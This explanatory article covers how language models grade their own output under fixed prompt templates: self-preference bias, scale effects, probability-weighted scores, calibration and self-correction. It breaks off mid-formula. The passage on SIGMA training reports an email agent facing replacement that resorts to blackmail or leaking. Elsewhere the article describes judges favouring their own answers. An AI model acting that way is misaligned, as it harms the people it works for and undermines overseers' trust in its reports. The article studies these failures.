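# How language models score their own output under a fixed prompt template, and how missing subject and language knowledge limits the score

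## What it means for a language model to score its own output

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it, one word or part of a word at a time. Developers build it by adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts a very large body of text well. Whatever information about the world those numbers end up holding is the model's stored knowledge. A prompt is the text that a person or another program sends to the model. Developers who need to send the same request thousands of times write a template, which is a prompt with slots that software fills with the parts that change.

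A developer can use a template to have a model grade its own answers. Suppose the developer wants to check a thousand answers. Software first sends each question to the model and stores the answer. It then inserts the question and answer into a second template, with an instruction to grade the answer from 1 to 5, and sends this to the model as a new prompt. The model continues the text as it would any other, and the software records the number in the continuation as the score. The model has no separate part for grading, so answering and grading differ only in the prompt.

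*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) includes a template of this kind for proofs from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The template instructs the model to act as a verifier, not a solver, and forbids it to repair anything. The model must check the solution step by step and classify each flaw as either an error that breaks the proof or a gap in the justification.

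The model that wrote the text is the generator, and the model that grades it is the judge. In self-evaluation, the same model does both. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) uses the term this way for comparisons between two answers, one of them written by the judge. A footnote in the paper cautions that a model answers under one prompt and judges under another, so it can behave somewhat differently in the two roles. The phrase "its own answer" is therefore loose. It means that the same model produced the text and the grade, and does not imply that the model remembers writing the text or recognises it.

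### Four relations between judge and generator

A model can grade its answer in the same conversation that produced it. The request for a grade comes right after the answer, so the judge's input contains the whole conversation: the question, any drafts, the intermediate reasoning, and the answer, marked as the model's earlier turn. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation.

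In a fresh conversation, the same model has no history and sees its earlier answer only as text the developer copies in. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 programs, documents and scripts containing 150 planted errors. It scored reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors a review found with the share of its complaints that were right. Review in a fresh conversation reached 28.6%, a single review in the original conversation 27.1%, and a second review in the original conversation 21.7%. The gap between the top two figures could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). An earlier version of the paper reported a clear advantage, which disappeared after Song averaged over runs and excluded one run whose records he could not verify. A fresh conversation is easy to set up and removes one possible source of bias, but this experiment does not show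 that it works better than a single review in the original conversation.

The judge may also be related to the generator, such as a larger model from the same release. Models in one family usually share a design and much of their training text. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a closer relationship called inheritance, in which developers create one model by training another further or by training it on the other's output. The two models can come from different companies, and outsiders often cannot tell that one inherits from the other because most developers do not disclose their training data.

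The remaining case is a judge unrelated to the model it scores, made by another developer and with no known common lineage. Researchers need this case as a baseline because a judge that overrates its own answers may simply be lenient with every model, and only its scores for unrelated models can show whether it is. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, therefore exclude related models from the comparison group. They concede that most models are probably related to some degree, through similar training data or training on each other's output, so "unrelated" means only that no relation is known.

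### Three forms of judging

Templates can call for several kinds of verdict. The simplest is a score for one answer, on a scale given in the template.

Another is a comparison, in which the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The order of the answers can affect the result, so researchers usually run each comparison again with the answers swapped. If the judge picks a different winner the second time, Pombal and colleagues record a tie, while Mahbub and Feng discard the case.

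In the third form, the judge answers yes or no to each item in a rubric, which is a list of criteria. HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 such criteria. Some criteria describe faults, so a "yes" lowers the score. Each criterion has a weight that the judge does not see, and software uses these weights to combine the judge's answers into an overall score.

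Results from one of these forms of judging do not always convert reliably into another. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), points out that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then prefer the second in a side-by-side comparison. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. A claim that a model "rates itself highly" is therefore incomplete unless it includes the form of judging used.

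The same survey gives a general description of the judge's task, which in words comes to this:

(result, explanation, feedback) = E(type of judging, criteria, text to judge, reference)

E stands for the evaluation, which one or more models carry out. Li and colleagues note that the wording of the template also influences the result. The inputs do not include the text's author, so authorship can affect the score only through something in the text or the conversation around it.

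The last input, the reference, is optional. It is an answer that the evaluators take as correct and show to the judge for comparison. The open-ended part of *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in nine languages, uses such references. The judge receives the question in the language of the test, a reference answer that medical experts have verified, and the model's answer. It scores the model's answer from 1 to 5 on each of completeness, agreement with the reference, clinical consensus, clinical appropriateness and safety, and the overall score is the mean of the five. Without a reference, the judge has only the criteria and its stored knowledge. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, such judging works poorly in fields where the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

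To find out whether a judge is any good, researchers compare its verdicts with those of people or of other judges. The plain percentage of agreement can mislead here, because two raters who both say "no" nearly all the time will agree nearly all the time, whatever they are looking at. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate expect if each rater gave verdicts at random while keeping their usual proportions of yes and no. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means full agreement. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) describes two fluent Hausa speakers who independently graded 128 answers to clinical questions, in English and Hausa. They agreed on whether the answer was harmful in 82.8% of cases, but kappa was only 0.22. Those two figures imply that chance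 alone would have produced agreement on about 78%, so the raters agreed only about 5 percentage points more often than expected by chance.

Percent agreement and kappa can point in opposite directions. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had two models judge the same 1,709 answers about revised medical guidelines. The judges agreed on whether the answer recognised the revision in 94.5% of cases, with a kappa of 0.57. They agreed less often, in 88.5% of cases, on whether the answer fully incorporated the revision, but kappa was higher, at 0.76. Both measures capture only agreement, so two judges with the same gap in their knowledge can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

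### What developers do with self-scores

One use of self-scoring is filtering, in which the model writes many answers and grades each, and the software keeps the best. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, write 200 solutions to each of 15 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. A single attempt per problem solved one of the 15, taking the most common of the 200 answers solved four, and keeping the answer with the highest self-score solved eight. On one problem, 124 of the 200 solutions ended in the same wrong number and only one solution was right. The right solution received a self-score of 0.98, while those with the common wrong answer received at most 0.36.

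A more recent system, *QED* (2026), applies the idea to proofs in research mathematics, with the same model as prover and verifier in separate conversations. With GPT-5.5 in both roles, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts confirmed all 17. That is a good record, but the sample is small. A verifier with a 10% chance of being wrong about each proof it accepted would still get all 17 right about one time in six. The result also doesn't show how many sound proofs the verifier rejected.

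Self-scores can also prompt a revision. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that entered the 2026 Olympiad with three versions of one model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. All three wrote proofs, and two also graded every proof eight times each as 0, 0.5 or 1, so they judged both their own proofs and those of closely related models. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 grades were 1. Otherwise it sent the best candidates back to the generators with the judges' criticisms, for up to eight rounds. The official graders awarded 30 points out of 42, one more than the gold-medal threshold, whereas the system's internal scores had implied about 32. The excess came entirely from two problems on which the judges had credited proofs that officially earned one point each. A separate jury of models later graded the proofs and also arrived at about 32. Moshkov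 and colleagues conclude that model judges share a blind spot, which is a different fault from favouring their own proofs.

A model's score of its own output can also serve as the reward in training, which is the number that training is meant to increase. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen 3.6-27B this way, using a document that describes how the model should behave. The model wrote test situations and a rubric for each, answered them, and then gave yes or no verdicts on its answers. The reward was the share of rubric items passed, multiplied by the share of the document's sections that the answer complied with. Training reduced the rate of misconduct from 79.1% to 9.0% on a separate benchmark, which measures how often an email agent facing replacement resorts to acts such as blackmail or leaking. The rate was 3.8% for a variant that used the self-scores only to select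 the best of 16 answers as training examples.

Benchmarking, the ranking of models on a common test, leads to self-evaluation mostly as a side effect, because organisers want strong judges and the strong models are usually being tested too. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, all three judges are also among the models under test. Each response receives the mean of the three judges' scores, so a third of the mark for a judge's own translation is self-evaluation.

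### An invented case in Swahili

In a hypothetical but plausible case, a nurse asks a model, in Swahili, for the first-choice treatment of a common infection. The model's answer is fluent and confident, but it names the drug that the national guideline recommended until its last revision. It also translates one clinical term word for word from English, producing a phrase no local clinician would use. Software then puts the question and answer into a template that asks the same model, in a new conversation, to score the answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy and clarity. The template contains no reference answer or guideline, and the model gives the answer a 5.

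Both faults occur in real answers. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, 5.9% of the answers from a small model, Qwen3-4B, retained outdated content even though the prompt contained the updated guideline. *HealMed* found terminology problems in 50.0% of Swahili answers across ten models. The models varied widely, and the two strongest scored about as well in Thai, Swahili and Zulu as in the languages with far more training text. Kenya's AI safety institute, in its contribution to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), reported some Swahili answers that switched to English and others based on a misreading of the prompt.

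The model may have given the 5 because it favours its own text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own model's answers higher than the other judges ranked them. Models also sometimes have the knowledge to catch an error but don't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most of the models it tested corrected errors in outside text more often than the same errors in their own output. But if the model's stored knowledge includes only the old guideline, it would give a 5 even if it were impartial.

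Partiality and missing knowledge can produce the same score, but they need different remedies. Using an unrelated judge would remove any partiality, but the new judge would also give a 5 if it had learned only the old guideline. Adding the current guideline to the template would let the judge catch the outdated drug, but wouldn't help with the clinical term.

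## How a fixed prompt template turns an answer into a score

A complete grading template can be short. The one below covers a single criterion, factual accuracy, and the words in braces mark its slots.

```
You are a careful examiner. Grade the answer below.

Criterion: factual accuracy. Ignore length, style and tone.

Scale:
1 = mostly false
2 = more false than true
3 = true in part, with a serious error
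4 = true apart from a minor error
5 = entirely true

Question: {question}
Answer: {answer}

First write one or two sentences on what is right and wrong
in the answer. Then give the score.

Reply only in this form:
Reasons: your sentences
Score: a whole number from 1 to 5
```

### The parts of a template

The opening line gives the model a role, and published templates often add the word "expert". *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models apply scoring scales, prints five templates, all of which address the model as an expert judge. The word may make a verdict stricter or more formal, and its effect on accuracy has to be measured, but it gives the model no facts about the subject.

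The criterion determines what counts toward the score and what evidence the model should use. In Kim and colleagues' template for news summaries, the model checks factual consistency against the source article but judges coherence from the summary alone.

The scale attaches a meaning to each number. Many templates also include a rule for doubtful cases, and these rules can conflict. Kim and colleagues reserve the top score for answers whose flaws are hard to find, if there are any. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had models grade plans for using software tools. Their template makes full marks the default and allows deductions only for a clear violation. The same model could give a slightly flawed answer 4 out of 5 under the first rule and full marks under the second.

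The reasons come before the score so that they can influence it. Each word a model writes becomes input for the next, so reasons written afterwards could only justify a score already given. In practice the benefit may be small. Verma and colleagues, whose template puts the justification after the number, switched one judge's step-by-step reasoning on and off in 24 comparisons. Its agreement with the correct verdicts never changed by more than 0.3 percentage points. However, the study used plans, which have a structure that a program can check, so reasons may help more with other kinds of text.

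The reply has a fixed form so that software can find the number. Kim and colleagues require JSON, a standard format made of labelled fields, as do Verma and colleagues. Replies sometimes break the format or contain a number outside the scale, and Kim and colleagues leave such replies out of one of their analyses. Excluding them is harmless only if the failures are unrelated to the quality of the answers.

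### One answer, from text to number

Suppose the question is "Why do we have leap years?" and the model answers, "The cycle of the seasons takes exactly 365.25 days, so we add a day to the calendar every fourth year." The answer is nearly right. The cycle takes about 365.2422 days, so the calendar skips three leap days every 400 years.

Given the template with this question and answer, the model writes after "Reasons:" that the answer explains the extra day correctly but 365.25 is slightly too high. It then writes "Score: 4". The software finds the word "Score" in the reply and stores the digit that follows, 4.

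That 4 is one of several numbers the model could have written. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose that after "Score:" the numbers 1 to 5 have probabilities of 0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.50 and 0.30. A setting called temperature controls how the software chooses among them. At temperature 0 it takes the most likely token, so the score is 4. At temperature 1 it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same answer gets a 5 about three times in ten.

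### The probability-weighted score

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, proposed using the whole set of probabilities. They multiply each point on the scale by its probability and add up the results:

score = Σ p(s) × s

For the leap-year answer this gives:

(0 × 1) + (0.05 × 2) + (0.15 × 3) + (0.50 × 4) + (0.30 × 5) = 4.05

Here the weighted score is almost the same as the most likely score. The difference matters when comparing two answers. Suppose another answer has probabilities of 0.15, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.05 for scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5. Its most likely score is also 4, so the two answers tie on that measure. Its weighted score is only 3.45, because most of the remaining probability lies below 4.

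Liu and colleagues criticized single-digit scores because one digit, such as 3 on a five-point scale, often dominates, and because models tend to give whole numbers even when the prompt requests decimals. Both tendencies produce ties that hide small differences in quality.

Weighting improved the scores modestly in Liu and colleagues' own test, which compared them with human ratings of news summaries. Spearman's correlation is 1 when two sets of scores put the summaries in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Weighting raised it from 0.346 to 0.401 with GPT-3.5 as the judge, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 with GPT-4. On another rank correlation, Kendall's tau, weighting lowered GPT-4's result from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues attribute this drop to the many ties in the unweighted scores, which they say inflate Kendall's tau.

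The model may put part of its probability on tokens that are not scores, such as a word or a space. If 10% went to such tokens, the plain sum would be 10% too low. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore gives a version of the formula that divides each probability by the total for the five scale points.

Some developers do not reveal token probabilities. GPT-4's did not at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by running the template 20 times at temperature 1 and counting how often each score came up. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) uses the same procedure. With only 20 runs, the estimated score for the leap-year answer would typically differ from 4.05 by about 0.2.

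When a template asks for reasons before the score, the probabilities after "Score:" may not reflect how much the score could vary between runs. Once the model has written that the answer contains a minor error, the template's wording points to a 4, and the model may give 4 nearly all the probability. Another run might produce different reasons and a different score. Liu and colleagues avoid this by having the model write general evaluation steps beforehand and then fill in only the score. With a template like the one above, averaging the scores from several complete runs accounts for this variation better than the probabilities from one run.

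Researchers still use weighted scores, sometimes on much finer scales. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o grades answers from 0 to 100, and a judge that puts 60% of its probability on 30 and 40% on 40 produces a score of 34. Such a score can look more precise than it is, because it describes how one model divides its probability under one template, and another template can change that division for the same answer.

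### How the score moves when the answer stays the same

Scores vary between runs even when the developer changes nothing. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to 29 questions, with 50 runs per pair. On average, 13.6% of runs went against the majority verdict for that pair. The average was 2.9% on 14 of the questions and 23.6% on the other 15. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the overall rate to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other.

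These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary use. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality and shuffled their order between runs, which may have caused some of the changes. But scores for single answers also varied. On a 10-point scale, one score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points, while the average gap between the two answers in a pair was below 0.4 points for both judges.

Yagubyan also tested a second template that made an equivalent request in different words. Under each template, both judges compared the answers to ten of the questions 20 times each, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs. With so few pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 49% even if the pairs were independent, and they are not fully independent because both judges saw the same ten questions. The new template also added step-by-step instructions, so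 slightly more than the wording changed.

Verma and colleagues tested a larger change to the template and had a more reliable standard for checking the judge's scores. A program compared each plan with a known correct plan and scored it on four measures, such as whether it used the right tools in the right order. The judge scored the same measures, and 100% agreement meant that its scores matched the program's exactly. The standard template defined each measure in detail. When they replaced it with a few sentences of general instruction, agreement for one judge, Qwen3-32B, fell by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points, depending on task difficulty. Agreement for a different judge, grading a different model's plans, fell by 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 on medium ones but rose by 0.8 on hard ones.

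Part of that loss arises because the detailed template describes how the program scores, including what it ignores, while the short one leaves most of this out. A judge with the detailed template can therefore match the program more closely without being any better at recognising a good plan. The program's rules are also open to dispute. A human annotator agreed with it on 92.7% of verdicts overall, but on only 82.5% of those about the inputs to each tool, where the program penalises harmless extras.

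A single line of the template can also affect the score. Verma and colleagues changed the default from full marks to half marks for hard tasks on which the judge did not see the correct plan. Averaged over six judges, agreement rose by no more than 1 point for plans from the three strongest generators, but by 4.1 and 5.6 points for plans from the two weakest. The original default had been too lenient on weak plans. Because such leniency can look like favouritism, comparing self-scores with scores for other models' work makes sense only if both use the same template.

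### Changing the scale

The choice of numbers is easy to overlook, because a five-point and an eleven-point scale seem to measure the same judgement. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) tested 16 scales on five recent models. The scales differed in length (3, 5, 11 or 21 points), in whether they ran from negative to positive or started at zero or above, and in whether they allowed decimals. The models rated 1,700 news sentences for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 online comments for toxicity.

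To compare the results, Jo and colleagues converted every score to a range from 0 to 1:

converted score = (score − lowest point) / (highest point − lowest point)

For example, a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes 0.75. When two scales differed in only one respect, the converted score changed by about 0.10 on average, or a tenth of the scale. About 20% of texts moved into a different third of the scale, for instance from "not toxic" to "moderately toxic".

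Some of this movement is unavoidable. A three-point scale of whole numbers converts to only 0, 0.5 and 1, so a model that would otherwise give 0.3 has to round. Jo and colleagues also do not subtract the movement that rerunning the same prompt would cause. Rounding and reruns cannot easily explain the toxicity results, though. When decimals were allowed, models put 47–52% of comments in the top third of scales with negative numbers, but only 12–22% in the top third of scales without them. Jo and colleagues suggest that the models treated 0 as "not toxic" even when it was the middle of the scale. They recommend scales without negative numbers for qualities that run from absent to strong.

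Scores were almost equally sensitive to the scale with and without a detailed rubric, which suggests that much of the problem comes from turning a judgement into a number. More reasoning reduced the average movement in scores by at most 0.016 of the scale.

Kim and colleagues isolated that step by reversing the scale, so that 1 means excellent instead of 5, and leaving the rest of the template unchanged. Subtracting the reversed score from 6 converts it back to the usual scale, so a judge that follows the descriptions should give the same score both times. They also ran the usual version twice, because a judge whose scores vary between identical runs will also give different scores after a reversal. For four of the seven judges, the table shows how often the two scores for a news summary matched exactly.

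| Judge | Usual scale, run twice | Usual scale against reversed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 25 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 17 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4 |

Gemma-4-31B was the most repeatable of the four judges, but the reversal affected it far more than it affected GPT-5.4. In another test, on a ten-point scale, Gemma's agreement fell from 95.6% on a rerun to 62.3% after the reversal. Reversal caused more disagreement than a rerun in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five sets of texts, and the gap exceeded 2 points in 30.

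The experiment shows that the score reflects the model's habits with digits as well as its opinion of the text. It cannot show which of the two scores is better. A scale on which 1 is the best score is also unusual, and people would probably make mistakes with it too.

### Making scores steadier

Developers can avoid some of this variation by running a template several times and averaging the scores. Kim and colleagues suggest averaging one score from the usual scale with one from the reversed scale, which improved the match with human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations. But much of the benefit may come from having two scores rather than from reversing the scale. When they compared this mixed average with the average of two runs on the usual scale and the average of two runs on the reversed scale, it did not clearly beat both in any of 20 combinations.

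*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RULERS. A model first turns a human rubric into a checklist, which software stores so that it stays the same for every text. The judging model marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence, which software checks against the text where it can. A statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored examples then converts the marks into a score on the human scale.

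With GPT-4o-mini grading student essays, RULERS reached a weighted kappa of 0.71 with human scores, compared with 0.46 for a prompt that simply requested a score. Weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. RULERS scores were also more stable when Hong and colleagues reworded the rubric. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B grading summaries, however, RULERS reached only 0.21, compared with 0.26 for a simpler checklist method. RULERS also had an advantage in the main comparison, because the other methods did not get the 200 human-scored examples. Hong and colleagues report that these examples alone do not account for the improvement. Still, the examples provide human judgements that no template wording could, and a model grading its own answers usually has nothing similar.

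Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, offer a way to find out whether a template is steady enough to use. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates the ability of a student from the difficulty of the questions. Choi and colleagues use it to separate the quality of a text from the effects of the prompt:

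P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

The left side is the probability that a text gets a score of at least k. θ is the quality of the text as the judge perceives it, and β_k is the quality at which the probability of a score of k or more is 50%. α measures how sharply the prompt separates better texts from worse ones. Choi and colleagues made three altered copies of each prompt, with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. θ has to be the same for all four versions, so any differences between the versions must show up in α and β_k.

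They then checked whether the judge used the scale similarly across the four versions, and how much of the variation in θ was real difference rather than uncertainty in the estimate. None of the seven judges met the standards for both checks on every criterion. More detailed instructions often made a judge's use of the scale more consistent. When GPT-4o rated how natural a chat reply sounded, variation between the versions fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with detailed instructions, and to 0.01 when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning (below 0.10 counts as acceptable). With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, adding the request for step-by-step reasoning raised the variation from 0.21 to 0.47, so a developer has to test a template on the model that will use it.

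### Why a repeatable score can still be wrong

It helps to think of a score as the sum of three parts:

score = deserved score + constant error + random error

Averaging reduces the random error but not the constant error. If the runs are independent, the average of 16 has a quarter of the margin of error of a single run, so Yagubyan's margin would shrink from 1.2 points to 0.3. But a model that had learned that the seasons take exactly 365.25 days could give the leap-year answer a 5 in every run, with every wording and whichever direction the scale runs.

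Measures of reliability can hide a judge's errors. Yagubyan calculated that a majority vote needs 11 runs on average to reach the "right" verdict 95% of the time, but "right" here means matching the majority of the same judge's 50 runs, which may itself be wrong.

Choi and colleagues found that judges of computer-generated images ranked them very reliably once the wording of the prompt was fixed. By their measure, between 80% and 96% of the variation in estimated quality reflected real differences between the images. Yet the correlation between the judges' scores and human ratings was close to zero, so the judges were apparently measuring something other than what people meant by image quality.

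Agreement between different judges doesn't guarantee that a score is right either, because the template can produce that agreement. In Verma and colleagues' study, pairs of judges gave the same verdict 79.1% of the time when they could see the correct plan and 92.6% of the time when they could not. Verma and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to the instruction to give full marks by default, which most judges followed when they had no clear reason to deduct.

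### What the template leaves to the model

A template fixes the criteria, the scale and the form of the reply for every answer, but the facts needed to apply the criteria have to come from elsewhere. Sometimes the developer can supply them in a slot, as Kim and colleagues do with the source article in their template for scoring summaries. For six of the seven models they tested as judges, reversing the scale disturbed scores for factual consistency less than it disturbed scores for coherence or relevance. They hypothesise that judgements are steadier when the model can check them against a text, though some of their other criteria do not fit this pattern.

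The leap-year template has no such slot, so the model can give the answer a 4 only if it already knows that 365.25 is too high. Another of Kim and colleagues' templates instructs the judge to solve the problem before grading the answer. This is sensible if the judge can solve the problem, but in self-evaluation it only gives the same model a second attempt with no new facts.

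## How well a model can tell that its own answer is wrong

A model's second attempt can improve on its first without new facts, because the model may already have enough information to reject the answer it has just written. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but confirming that 89 × 97 works takes one multiplication. Software also picks a model's words partly at random, so an answer may contain a word that the model gave a low probability.

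### The probability that an answer is true

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested a template that shows a model a question and an answer the same model wrote earlier, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. They measured the probability that the model's next token is A, which they call P(True).

The models, now long out of date, answered trivia questions, maths problems and programming tasks. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size. On short answers, P(True) improved further when the prompt listed several of the model's other attempts at the same question.

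Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) mostly stayed near 50%. With 20 examples, it became a reasonable guide to how often the model was right. Models of every size were also better at classifying answers from smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may be borderline cases for that model, or that it may be overconfident about them.

### A worked calibration table

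Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers and states 80% confidence in each, about 80 of them will be right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 5 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each row weighted by its share of the answers:

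ECE = (0.20 × 5) + (0.30 × 10) + (0.50 × 15) = 11.5 points

The model's average confidence is 83.5%, and 74% of its answers are right, so it is overconfident by 9.5 percentage points. This gap is smaller than the ECE because the model is slightly underconfident in the first row, which offsets some of the overconfidence in the other two.

A model's scores can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. If all 100 answers had a score of 74%, the ECE would be zero, but the scores would be useless for choosing between answers. AUROC measures separation as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and the answers in the table give only 0.59.

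The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The model in the table scores 0.203, slightly worse than the 0.192 it would get by stating 74% confidence every time.

### How well calibrated models are

Real models show a similar pattern. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, most released in 2024 or 2025. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones.

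One test varied the difficulty directly. Models guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age already reached, and stated the probability that the guess would be close enough. When "close enough" meant within one year, the stated probability averaged 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. When it meant within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The stated probability rose as the task got easier, but by less than the true probability did. The five reasoning models, which write out long intermediate work before answering, tracked the difficulty much better, with a correlation of 0.94 between stated and true probabilities, compared with 0.48 for the other six models.

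Newer models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer (0.105), but five models did worse than random guessing. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the easier version of the test and mildly overconfident on the harder one.

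Part of the problem is how models report confidence, because their internal state sometimes contains better information. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evaluation of Large Language Model based on Glass-box Features*, asked two small models to score their own answers. Those scores correlated only weakly with GPT-4's ratings (0.15 and 0.18), whereas a measure computed from the answers' token probabilities reached 0.60 and 0.61. Training can also improve the reports. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training that penalised confident errors led the model to express uncertainty about most of its wrong answers, without reducing its accuracy.

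Even badly calibrated scores can be useful for ranking. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compares three ways of prompting agents for their confidence. All three produced overconfident scores that could still help sort likely successes from likely failures. To read such scores as probabilities, a developer must first correct them using cases with known outcomes.

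### Training a model to predict its judge

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, argue that much of the ability to self-evaluate exists before any special training. They worked mainly with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had learned to continue text but had no further training as an assistant. After each answer, the model had to add five whole numbers from 0 to 9, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4 scored the same answers on the same scales, and Zhang and colleagues measured how well the two sets of scores matched:

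match = (1 − average difference / 9)²

With only a few examples in the prompt, the model's scores reached a match of 0.63 with GPT-5.4's on one set of test prompts. The two differed by roughly 1.8 points on average.

Training then alternated between two phases. In the first, the model wrote answers and scores, and its reward depended 70% on GPT-5.4's rating of the answer and 30% on how closely the model's scores matched GPT-5.4's. In the second, software replaced the model's scores with GPT-5.4's, and the model learned to reproduce them. The second phase did not train the model on the text of the answers, so that learning to score better would not make its answers worse.

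Fifteen rounds of this used 160 different examples. The match rose to 0.73, with an error of about 1.3 points, compared with a match of 0.68 for a one-phase method that used about 5,000 examples. The training also improved the match with Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 0.59 to 0.67, so the model had not merely learned GPT-5.4's quirks.

Such a large effect from so little data supports the view that the training drew out an existing ability. But the initial match may have required little insight. Zhang and colleagues compare it with random guessing, which a model could also beat by always giving typical scores, whatever the answer said. Training seems to have added more than this, because the trained model also predicted very high and very low scores well, and the untrained model did not.

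A model's scores can also match a judge's and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all the evaluators in the study were language models. When GPT-5.4 gives a false answer a high score for correctness, the training rewards the small model for doing the same.

A model can also predict a low score without identifying the error. For example, if GPT-5.4 usually gives low scores to the model's answers about drug doses, the model might learn to predict low scores for all of them. Software could use these predictions to decide when to send a question to a stronger model, but they would not help anyone correct a wrong dose.

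### Revising without outside feedback

If a model can tell that its answer is wrong, asking it to review and revise its work should raise its accuracy. Several early papers reported such gains. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced some of them to the use of known right answers. In those experiments, software checked each answer against the right one and asked for a revision only if the model's answer was wrong. The model was never asked to revise a right answer, so revision could not lower its accuracy.

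This procedure raises accuracy even when the model revises by guessing at random. Suppose a model gets 70% of four-option questions right, and picks at random from the other three options whenever the software rejects its answer. It will reach 80% after one revision without recognising any of its errors.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiments with and without labels. The table shows the percentage of right answers, with up to two rounds of revision.

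| Model and test | First answer | Revised with labels | Revised without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The GPT-4 figures come from only 200 questions per test, so the smaller drops could be due to chance. But two rounds of revision without labels lowered accuracy for all four models tested, and rewording the review prompt did not reverse the result.

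A simple formula helps to explain why strong models can lose accuracy:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × s

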